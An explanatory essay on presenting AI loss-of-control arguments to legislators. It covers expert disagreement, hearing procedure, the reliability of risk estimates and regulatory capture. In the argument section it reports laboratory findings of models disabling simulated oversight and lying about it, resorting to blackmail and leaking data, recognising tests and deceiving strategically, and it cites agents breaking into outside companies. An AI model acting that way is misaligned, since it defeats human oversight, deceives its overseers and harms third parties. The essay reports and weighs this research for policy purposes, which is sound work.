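# Loss-of-control arguments about AI before lawmakers: whether they belong there and how hearings have received them

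## What the arguments claim and what a hearing can do

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. The worry is about as old as computing; Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. Since 2023, researchers and AI company executives have brought it to legislators in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and some have added that the result could be human extinction. Few legislators can check the technical argument themselves. They also have to weigh it against documented present harms from AI, such as fraud, discrimination, abusive images, unsafe chatbots and job loss.

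The terms "existential risk" and "catastrophic risk" also come up often and are easy to confuse. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths or enormous economic loss, whether or not humanity survives it. Loss of control might lead to either, but a catastrophe might also happen without it, for instance if a terrorist group used an obedient AI system to design a weapon.

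### The argument, step by step

Two recent reviews help separate the tested parts of the argument from the extrapolated parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, assesses the science for policymakers using evidence published before December 2025. More than 100 independent experts wrote it, including nominees of over 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades 19 studies of AI models available up to mid-2025 on whether each study measured the property in question, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its result would carry over to real use. The lead author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so the review's modest verdict deserves some extra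 weight.

The argument has four steps. An "aim" here is shorthand for an outcome towards which a system's behaviour tends, and implies nothing about consciousness.

1. Developers aim at systems more capable than people. The leading companies declare this openly, and firms are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in the infrastructure to train and run AI. Whether they will succeed, and when, is a forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, and they range from stagnation to an acceleration of progress.

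2. Training does not reliably produce the aims that developers intend. Engineers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. A training procedure adjusts the strength of its internal connections until it scores well, and a system can score well for the wrong reason. In one experiment researchers trained an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, feedback from people made systems better at convincing evaluators that an answer was right, but no better at finding right answers. So the step has experimental support, on a small scale. There is early evidence that more capable systems exploit such flaws in feedback more often, but nobody knows how far that trend goes.

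3. A capable system with other aims may resist correction. The reasoning, known as instrumental convergence, is that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, holds resources and avoids interference. In laboratory tests, models with instructions to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false accounts of what they had done. The House of Lords Library, in a briefing for a debate in January 2026, describes a test in which models with harmless business goals resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information inside an invented company. Researchers built all of these situations on purpose. Incident evidence is newer: in July 2026, by OpenAI's own account, its agents broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

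4. Oversight weakens as AI does more of the work. People may stop supervising because the system's decisions are too fast or too complex to follow, or because competitors are automating and they feel they must keep up. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Models also regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, which makes good test results less reassuring. These findings concern individuals and single tests. That whole companies or governments would lose their grip in the same way is extrapolation.

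The argument concludes that at some level of capability people lose the power to correct AI systems and cannot get it back. No experiment directly tests this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for such a loss of control: the systems must have the necessary capabilities, tend to use them against human control, and be deployed with enough access and permissions to do damage. Based on evidence up to December 2025, the report's experts judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities, especially the ability to work alone for long stretches. They added that the length of task an agent could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so the judgement dates quickly. Extinction is a further extrapolation, because the uncontrolled system would also need to have or gain control of something like weapons.

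Uuk and colleagues called loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, a judgment about the quality and direction of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. The evidence varied across the eight properties they examined. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, though the graders could not tell whether the models were pursuing a goal or reproducing patterns drawn out by artificial prompts. The two studies of autonomous replication, the ability of a system to copy itself and keep running, had opposite results. No study scored well on whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory.

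The two reviews disagree about situational awareness, which is a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as the fact that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes leading models as starting to show it reliably. Uuk and colleagues rated it "weakly implausible" because the studies they graded could not distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text, and the strongest of those studies found evidence against it. The older models in their sample may explain part of the disagreement.

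They also point out that a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities might itself be irresponsible, so strong evidence may never exist before control is lost, and no committee can change that. A legislator can therefore infer less from thin evidence than it seems, because such evidence is consistent with both a harmless technology and a dangerous one that nobody can safely test. But a claim that includes a reason for its own lack of proof is also very hard to refute.

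### How far experts disagree

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research project that surveys researchers who have published at major AI conferences. Those reported here are from its 2023 survey, and opinion may have changed since. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reproduces one version of the question, which asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions, and its *FAQ* on methods puts the median answer to each at 5% or 10%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that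 group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

Individual estimates range from effectively zero, for the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, to 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, according to Field (2025) in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. To investigate such disagreement, Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, expect future systems to have no drives of their own, and tend to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs". Those in the other expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have held both views.

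Field also found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and that the least worried were the least familiar with such ideas. He reads this as a failure of communication, but the causation could as easily run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to study the subject. The sample is small, only a tenth of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers in it came through the fellowship programme Field belonged to. Legislators can still use the survey to decide what to ask witnesses. Two witnesses with equally good credentials may differ because one expects future AI to have aims and the other does not.

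A witness who tells a committee that the chance of catastrophe is 10% is stating how strongly they believe it will happen. The figure is not a frequency, because there are no past cases to count, and it does not come from a tested model like those insurers use for floods. A survey median summarises many such beliefs, but it is still not a measurement of the risk. It can show that concern is common among people who build these systems, which is useful to know if another witness has called the idea a fringe view. Whether such figures should guide policy is a separate dispute.

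Two such numbers are comparable only if they refer to the same event over the same period. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged in late 2025 that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The definition of "catastrophic" was broad enough to include either over a million deaths or over 100 billion dollars in financial losses, which a single severe hurricane can cause. The estimates also depended on the assumed response. With pragmatic countermeasures in place, only five risks remained above 10%, including environmental harm and unemployment.

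A speaker can warn about loss of control without putting a number on the risk. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, spoke of autonomous systems that might evade human control. He said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios and argued only that it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm.

### How a hearing works

*Hearings in the House of Representatives*, a Congressional Research Service guide, describes hearings as the main formal way congressional committees gather information early in policymaking. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, has the final say over which witnesses to invite. In the House, the minority party can call its own witnesses on at least one day, but its power is limited. House rules make a committee the "sole judge" of what testimony is pertinent, and it need not let witnesses stray from the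 announced subject (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

A witness usually files a written statement in advance, often 24 to 48 hours before the hearing, and then gives a spoken summary, customarily limited to five minutes, or roughly 700 words. The Congressional Research Service's (CRS) *House Committee Hearings* (2015) describes the House procedure. Members then ask questions, and in the House each member's five minutes include the answers. Staff often draft the questions, partly to build a public record, according to the CRS report *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). After the session, staff may prepare further questions. The committee commonly prints the transcript, though it has no duty to do so, according to the CRS report *Hearings in the U.S. Senate* (2010). A hearing does not oblige anyone in the executive branch to reply.

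This format suits personal accounts better than long arguments. In five minutes, a parent can describe what a chatbot did to a child and leave little out. An argument with four steps, each supported to a different degree, rarely fits in that time, and a witness who has to cut something will probably cut the qualifications. Members take turns asking questions, so a senator who has found the weak step may have no time left to pursue it. The written statement can give the full argument to those who read it.

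Parliaments on the Westminster model, such as those of Britain, Canada and Australia, more often work through inquiries. A committee chooses a subject and publishes a call for written evidence, which anyone may answer. The members then decide, with advice from their staff, whom to question in person. British witnesses usually go straight to questions, while Canadian ones tend to begin with a short statement. The committee publishes the transcripts and most of the written submissions. Its members, who come from several parties, try to agree on a report with recommendations, and the government answers in writing. The British government by convention replies within two months, and a Canadian House of Commons committee can request a reply within 120 days. The Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, for example, reported on 1 December 2023, and the government responded in February 2024. Ministers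 can reject every recommendation, but they must do so publicly and usually give reasons.

### Which witnesses legislators hear

In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You (2023) compiled records of 74,082 U.S. congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. About a quarter of the witnesses were government officials. Just under 9% came from corporations, and slightly less than that from think tanks and universities combined. They also searched House transcripts for words that tend to accompany analysis rather than anecdote or personal experience. Officials and researchers used the highest share of these words, and private citizens and religious representatives the lowest, a gap of about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. The measure is crude, since a witness can sound analytical and be wrong.

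They also found that committees invite more officials, researchers and corporations when a hearing has no bill attached. Once there is a bill, the balance shifts towards labour unions, trade associations and membership groups, because legislators want to know who will support the bill and who will fight it. Witnesses on loss of control are mostly researchers and company executives. If AI hearings follow this pattern, legislators will hear the loss-of-control argument mainly when there is no bill to vote on.

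Party politics also affects who is invited to testify. When the House majority and the president belonged to different parties, the share of officials among witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points and the share from think tanks and universities rose by two. Ban, Park and You's *Hearings on the Hill*, a book on the same data, argues that partisanship and close competition for power shape what legislators learn. According to *How Congress Gathers Information* (Ban, Park and You, 2025), members pick witnesses who fit their legislative goals and political interests. An invitation is therefore some evidence of what the chair wanted aired, but little evidence of where most experts stand.

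Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to check technical claims and advise committees on new technologies, and a new Republican majority in the House ended its funding in 1995. Ban and colleagues found that the two House committees that had used the office most then cut the share of their witnesses from think tanks and universities by at least 24%. A likely reason is that the office's staff had helped committees find the right scientists and judge between competing opinions. Judging between competing opinions is also the main task for a committee hearing loss-of-control arguments.

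### Five results to look for

Hearings seldom settle technical questions, so it is fairer to judge them by their results. Readers can check five results against the public record. A result that follows a hearing was not necessarily caused by it, since a senator may have drafted a bill beforehand and a company may change course because of a lawsuit.

1. Facts disclosed. A witness gives the committee information that the public did not have, such as an internal test result or an unreported incident. An opinion that the witness has already published does not count.

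2. Positions put on record. An executive, a minister or a legislator commits to a view that others can quote back later. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, told a Commons committee that she was thinking of legislation for specific areas of AI instead of one large bill. Within days its chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, said the committee would hold her to her commitment to legislate.

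3. Bills introduced. In Congress this is a weak sign, because any member can introduce a bill and most bills die. In a Westminster parliament it depends on the sponsor: a government bill will probably pass, while a bill from a backbencher is often just a way to make a point.

4. Laws passed. Here the wording counts, because a law that follows warnings about loss of control may deal only with other harms, or may require companies to publish safety plans without limiting what they build.

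5. Changes in conduct by companies or agencies. A developer might delay a release or admit outside testers, and an agency might start running tests of its own. None of this requires a law, and without one a company can go back to its old practice whenever it likes.

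## The case for and against putting them to legislators

People who agree about the technology often disagree about whether witnesses should present a partly untested argument to legislators who cannot check it. This question is separate from whether the argument is true.

### What developers say they fear

Some people who build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, say their work might kill everyone. The simplest argument for testimony is that elected bodies are entitled to know this. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and wrote that people in the industry sincerely think this could happen before 2030. Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at Anthropic who works on alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend), backed him up. He put the chance that AI wipes out humanity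 within ten years above 10%, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

Campaigners now act on this entitlement systematically. ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent extinction from superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks), says it informs lawmakers "without mincing words". Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the purpose is to build common knowledge of the risks through honest, direct meetings.

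The argument holds even if the developers are wrong about the risk. If a company's staff expect a fair chance of catastrophe and keep building, that bears on how closely anyone should supervise the company. The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* quotes the journalist Ian Prasad Philbrick, who writes that some developers have persuaded themselves to stay because they believe leaving would give the field to less careful rivals. A legislature is one of the few bodies that can weaken that excuse, because it can make a rule that binds every firm in the country.

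David Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, grants that the insiders mean what they say. But in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), he denies that their sincerity gives anyone else a reason to believe them. He adds that nearly the whole AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalists, an online movement long occupied with the dangers of AI. If he is right, the opinions of ten worried insiders may not be largely independent. The argument that legislators are entitled to know what developers fear can still hold, because it presents the fear only as a belief. But a witness who makes that argument should also tell legislators that equally qualified researchers put the risk near zero.

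### Slow law and early warning

Legislation takes years, and a new agency may need even longer to hire people who understand what they are inspecting. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) therefore argues that society cannot wait until transformative AI exists before building the capacity to govern it. It leaves open whether and when such AI will arrive, and addresses readers who already think it possible. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues more loosely in an interview for Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that many people should already be working on the problem if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can do, were possible at any time in the next 30 years.

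Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that general intelligence seems remote, so there is still plenty of time to solve alignment, and policymakers with limited resources should deal with nearer harms first. Part of its evidence was that AI agents were nowhere close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician, but later systems have overtaken that July 2025 judgement.

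Another objection is that early rules may regulate the wrong things. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, complains that many state and federal proposals treat AI as a static, uniform technology, and that many state laws have no expiry date and include few ways to find out whether they work. The case for early warning is therefore much stronger for technical staff and incident reporting than for detailed limits on systems that nobody has yet seen. Staff and reporting systems take time to set up and stay useful if the forecasts change, but the limits may be obsolete before they take effect.

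### The price of a softer message

A witness who fears that AI will cause extinction may decide to talk about a milder risk instead. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this is a mistake. His essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a dinner where worried guests were urged to speak their minds to an elected official, but mentioned only that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping people out.

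Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to name the threat of extinction openly and ask for stronger rules, but they did not. The bill grew weaker as it moved through the legislature and was then vetoed. Around that time, Senator Ted Cruz was saying that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance was saying that it would entrench the big technology firms. Soares writes that people can often tell when someone is being "fishy". He concludes that politicians saw an ordinary industry seeking favourable rules, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for an annual report.

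One of the bill's drafters, a friend of his, drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares concedes that the episode cannot decide between them. His newer evidence is the praise that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky collected for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it has an obvious gap for this purpose. Most elected officials declined to comment, and at the time he wrote, the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. (ControlAI, which speaks just as bluntly, counts more than 110 British lawmakers among its supporters.)

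*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the contrary advice. It cites polls in which 89% of Britons wanted an independent AI regulator with real powers and 80% of Americans wanted safety rules even if they slowed development. With that much public support, a witness may not need to open with extinction. Candour also depends on what the witness believes. Someone who puts the risk at one in four and fears that a clumsy halt would make matters worse would misrepresent their own view by simply demanding that development stop.

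Soares's argument is more persuasive when a witness testifies more than once. If she discusses only biological weapons this year and returns next year to say that people are about to lose control of AI, members will reasonably wonder what else she left out.

### Can the probabilities support a policy?

A witness's candour about the probability of an AI catastrophe does not help legislators if the estimate is worthless. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that such estimates are too weak a basis for policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. They do not object to forecasting as an academic exercise, but they question its legitimacy as a basis for government action. A tipster at the Kentucky Derby does not have to explain the odds, but a government that restricts what people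 may do must justify itself to them, so it needs a forecast that a sceptic could examine. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways of producing such a forecast.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these is a basis for estimating how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

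Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a tested theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroid impacts. They have observed thousands of small ones, can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and can estimate from physics how big an impact would cause global catastrophe. No comparable theory covers technological progress and government. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous writer titotal argues that extrapolating the trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a minute risk of extinction, but that trend reflects current systems, and the worry is about future ones.

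That leaves personal judgement, and estimates vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Individual estimates varied far more than these medians suggest. An AI expert at the 75th percentile said 12%, at least a hundred times the figure given by a superforecaster at the 25th.

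Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why, for rare events, a committee can't simply trust the forecaster with the best record. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything they predict, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them exactly. The other does the same but never goes below a floor ε of 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Their forecasts differ for only about one event in a hundred. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the better forecaster's average advantage is of order ε². Random variation in the average score falls only as 1/√N, where N is the number of forecasts, so telling the two apart takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which uses squared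 errors, it takes about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

They also suspect that the estimates run too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They say policymakers should ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' guesses. The numbers also mean little to the people who receive them. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her estimate of doom was only 15%.

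Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that words are no more reliable than numbers and that they conceal the disagreement. When an analyst asked 23 NATO officers what phrases such as "highly likely" meant to them, their answers differed widely. "Negligible", the word Narayanan and Kapoor use, is just as vague. She also points to Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, for which there was no tidy reference class either. Metaculus opened a question about it on 11 December 2021, and its forecasters put the probability at 34% within days, 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, while newspapers contradicted one another.

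The Ukraine example shows that numerical forecasts can be informative about an unusual political event. But those forecasters had troop movements to watch and learned within eleven weeks whether they were right, whereas nobody will ever score a forecast of extinction. Hickman is more convincing when she says that the main value for policymakers is in identifying events that should change their minds. One person might put the chance of extinction at one in a million and another at 10%, and both could agree in advance that a crippling AI-enabled cyberattack would raise their concern.

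Narayanan and Kapoor have a problem too, because they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on AI Snake Oil (the newsletter's earlier name), asked how they could know. Nobody can be confident that a restriction increases a risk that nobody can estimate. They answer such complaints by saying that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a respectable principle of government, but it is a choice about who should bear the consequences of error, and it does not follow from the statistics.

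*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance that people will build something within a decade that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor would question the basis for the 1% figure. But they accept a role for government, and recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

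### Members who cannot check the reasoning

A committee that cannot follow the technical argument will judge it by who is speaking. Soares encourages this when he suggests asking anyone who is dismissive what they think they know that Nobel laureates, laboratory heads and the most cited researchers do not. A senator can also recognise a witness's standing and character without knowing any computer science. Senator Richard Blumenthal, welcoming a panel of AI insiders to a Senate hearing, praised them as among the main experts in the country and as "experts of conscience and conviction", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

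Experts with the same credentials disagree about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun all hold the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, but Hinton and Bengio warn of catastrophe while LeCun thinks the risk is effectively zero. Prospect reports that when Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter could respond only with astonishment. The magazine blames the assumption that people who make a technology must know best, and cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objected to how news coverage was constructing expertise. A *Washington Post* editorial quoted in The Week similarly complained that developers have no "special knowledge of what machines that do not yet exist will someday become".

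Bender and the *Post* are right about prediction but less so about observation, since a developer who has watched a model deceive its testers knows something that an outsider does not. A legislator can ask a witness to separate predictions from observations without having any technical training.

Surveys may reduce the reliance on one person's authority, because they draw on hundreds of people, but their results can be distorted when repeated. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey saw "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". He gave only the higher of the survey's medians and left out disempowerment, which people might survive. The respondents may also be unrepresentative. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an online discussion, puts the response rate of an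 AI Impacts survey at about 17%. It describes the danger as a milder version of treating the beliefs of philosophers of religion, who are mostly theists, as those of philosophers in general.

Sceptics also cite a survey, in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported the result in March 2025, and Brookings cites it against the idea that danger is near. The two surveys are compatible because they ask about different things. A researcher can doubt that today's methods will produce general intelligence and still fear whatever does produce it. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues more generally that a count of experts, all open to the same biases, is a poor substitute for evidence.

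Legislators also defer to specialists on drug safety and nuclear reactors, but in those fields established regulators assess the experts' competing claims. For advanced AI, such institutions are new or missing. Legislators' reliance on experts is a good reason to give committees technical advisers. It is a weaker reason to keep witnesses away, because members will vote on AI anyway and will know less without the testimony.

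### Prestige and protective rules

LeCun suspects that leading AI companies' warnings are a bid for regulatory capture, in which firms turn the rules meant to bind them to their own advantage. He argues that these companies exaggerate the danger and lawmakers respond with licences, tests and paperwork. Large companies can pay for these, but start-ups and groups that publish their models for anyone to use cannot, so the leaders face less competition. In 2023 Futurism quoted him accusing the heads of leading laboratories of attempting this. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he warned of capture "under the guise of AI safety" and blamed a "superiority complex" among companies that trust only themselves to build AI safely.

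He repeated the charge when Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun said companies were using questionable studies to scare people into accepting rules that would shut out open models. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, has also accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering".

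LeCun also worked for an AI company. *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), his written statement to the Senate intelligence committee that September, identifies him as Meta's chief AI scientist. Meta released its models openly, and Gizmodo's *Meta's AI guy* mocked his position as a plea not to regulate the company. Other sceptics have financial interests too. Brookings lists Meta among its donors, though it says donations do not influence its findings, and the *Post* belongs to Jeff Bezos, who co-founded an AI laboratory in 2025. Disqualifying witnesses who have a financial interest would leave committees with very few on either side.

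A cruder version of the charge is that the industry tells people its technology could kill them because that excites investors. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* makes this claim and points out that Coxon's warning came as Anthropic was planning a stock market flotation at a projected value of $2 trillion. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sees the same effect on governments, and says in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that talk of imminent AGI made them want unreliable systems and start using them in war.

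Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tested the factual premises of such claims. (Uuk's campaigning employer has an interest here too.) They found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the rise in generative AI investment, which grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had prompted both the investment and the fear. They also note that the signatories of the best-known statement on extinction risk include not only technology executives but also academics, politicians and others with no such stake. Their reply is aimed at the distraction argument, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from present harms, but it also counts against the prestige argument.

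A company can sincerely fear its own product and still prefer the rules it can most easily afford, so sincerity does not rule out regulatory capture. To detect capture, a legislator would do better to read the bill than to guess at motives, checking whether it covers small developers and open models and whether the firm that supports it would have to change anything.

### What failed predictions cost

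Marcus also complains that repeated exaggerated claims may leave nobody listening when true AGI arrives, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, a September 2026 R Street Institute commentary by Marc Hyden, puts AI doom in a line of failed prophecies that begins with the Mayan calendar and 21 December 2012.

Something like this happened in Washington in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August after extravagant promises, and many users were disappointed. Sacks declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned about loss of control for years, answered that the case "isn't about imminence". His reply is logically sound, because a missed date is evidence against the forecast but doesn't settle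 whether people could control such a system if it came later. But a witness who used a near date to win attention cannot expect much sympathy when he later says the date wasn't essential.

Sceptics can overstate their case too. TVW's report mentions frontier models that broke out of containment and hacked real companies. Such incidents make "proven wrong" look hasty, though they do not show that AGI is near.

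A witness who gives a probability instead of a date can't be proved wrong when nothing happens, because a 10% risk may never materialise. A committee may therefore come to treat the number as a way of sounding precise without risk. A warning also looks foolish if it leads to measures that prevent the catastrophe. In an essay that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends acknowledging uncertainty and adds that an honest search for evidence must be able to turn up signs that there is no danger. This is in tension with Soares's advice, unless a witness can be equally frank about the outcome she fears and how little she knows about its likelihood.

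### Fear and emergency powers

Frightened legislatures sometimes hand over powers that they struggle to take back, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe how even a small probability of catastrophe could lead them to do so. With billions of lives at stake, a 1% risk means an enormous expected loss, and a policymaker who took that figure at face value would have to consider "draconian measures" such as stopping AI development altogether. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero leads to the same conclusion, as in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile.

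*The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom Are Now Selling You AI Doom*, from the partisan newsletter The Dossier, claims that climate campaigners kept demanding state control as their deadlines passed, and that AI campaigners are following the same script. Its leading example is Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a moratorium on new data centres, but it quotes him on the danger of mass unemployment, not loss of control. The newsletter's argument, if sound, would count against alarm of any kind, including alarm about harms that are already happening.

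American politics has so far moved the other way. Trump has signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI, and has preferred a voluntary arrangement under which intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release. This is not much comfort, since emergency powers usually follow a shock, but it is a reason for legislators to discuss loss of control before any disaster. They would then have time to define what would trigger an intervention, give courts a role and set an expiry date. They will probably do none of this if they first take up the subject during an emergency.

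### An illustrative break-even calculation

How much do disagreements about probability matter to a vote? The following example is illustrative, and its figures are invented. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss L and has probability p. A measure costs C and reduces the risk by a share r, so that the probability falls from p to p(1 − r). The expected saving is prL. The measure pays if prL is greater than C, that is, if

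p > C/(rL).

Let L be $10 trillion and r be 1%, so that rL is $100 billion. A measure that costs $1 billion is then worth its cost only if the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1%, while one that costs $10 million is worth it if the probability exceeds 0.01%. Suppose one legislator puts the probability at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%.

| | $1 billion measure | $10 million measure |
|---|---|---|
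| Break-even probability | 1% | 0.01% |
| Legislator who estimates 0.1% (expected saving $100 million) | Votes against | Votes for |
| Legislator who estimates 10% (expected saving $10 billion) | Votes for | Votes for |

Their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, yet they disagree only about the expensive measure. To judge the cheap one, each only has to decide whether the probability is above one in ten thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar when they ask for policies that suit a range of estimates, although they would distrust the arithmetic.

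They would have some reason to, because the example simply assumes r, its most doubtful figure. If the true value were 0.01% instead of 1%, the $10 million measure would need a probability of 1%, and the $1 billion measure could not be justified even if catastrophe were certain. If the measure made things worse, for instance by moving development to a more reckless country, r would be negative and no probability could justify it. A journalist once asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he did not know, because China might not pause too, which is a doubt about r that requires no particular view of p.

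The baseline for r is also unclear. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that for an asteroid, the baseline is clearly what happens if nobody acts. AI companies already try to make their products controllable because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is hard to say what the risk would be without the measure.

The example also leaves out a good deal. Extinction has no price, so someone has to choose L, and the larger L is, the closer the threshold falls to zero, which is Pascal's wager again. C covers only money, and omits lost freedom and who pays, such as developers who depend on open models. The formula also ignores side benefits, like better security against ordinary hackers, and whether the same $10 million would do more good elsewhere. A legislature that approved every measure that passed this test could also spend a fortune on remote dangers, even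 if each bill were cheap.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the quarrel comes from treating three questions as one: whether the claim is true, whether legislators should hear it, and which law it would justify. People combine the answers in unexpected ways. Brookings thinks the danger is remote and that policymakers should spend most of their time on other things, but calls it crucial that they understand the danger. Thomas Claburn of the technology site *The Register*, quoted in The Week, finds Coxon and Hubinger unpersuasive but wants laws that would jail executives whose models do harm. Congressman Brad Sherman's office says it consulted Soares, who is about as alarmed as anyone, in developing a bill for research, the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*.

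Experiments, incidents and argument have to settle whether the loss-of-control claim is true, not a developer's sincerity or a company's share price. Legislators need much less than proof to justify hearing it. It is enough that informed people hold the view, that the consequences would be large if they were right, and that members also hear from those who disagree. Members have sometimes raised such concerns without waiting for a witness. At a congressional subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026, lawmakers aired their own anxieties about AI and the discussion turned existential, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026).

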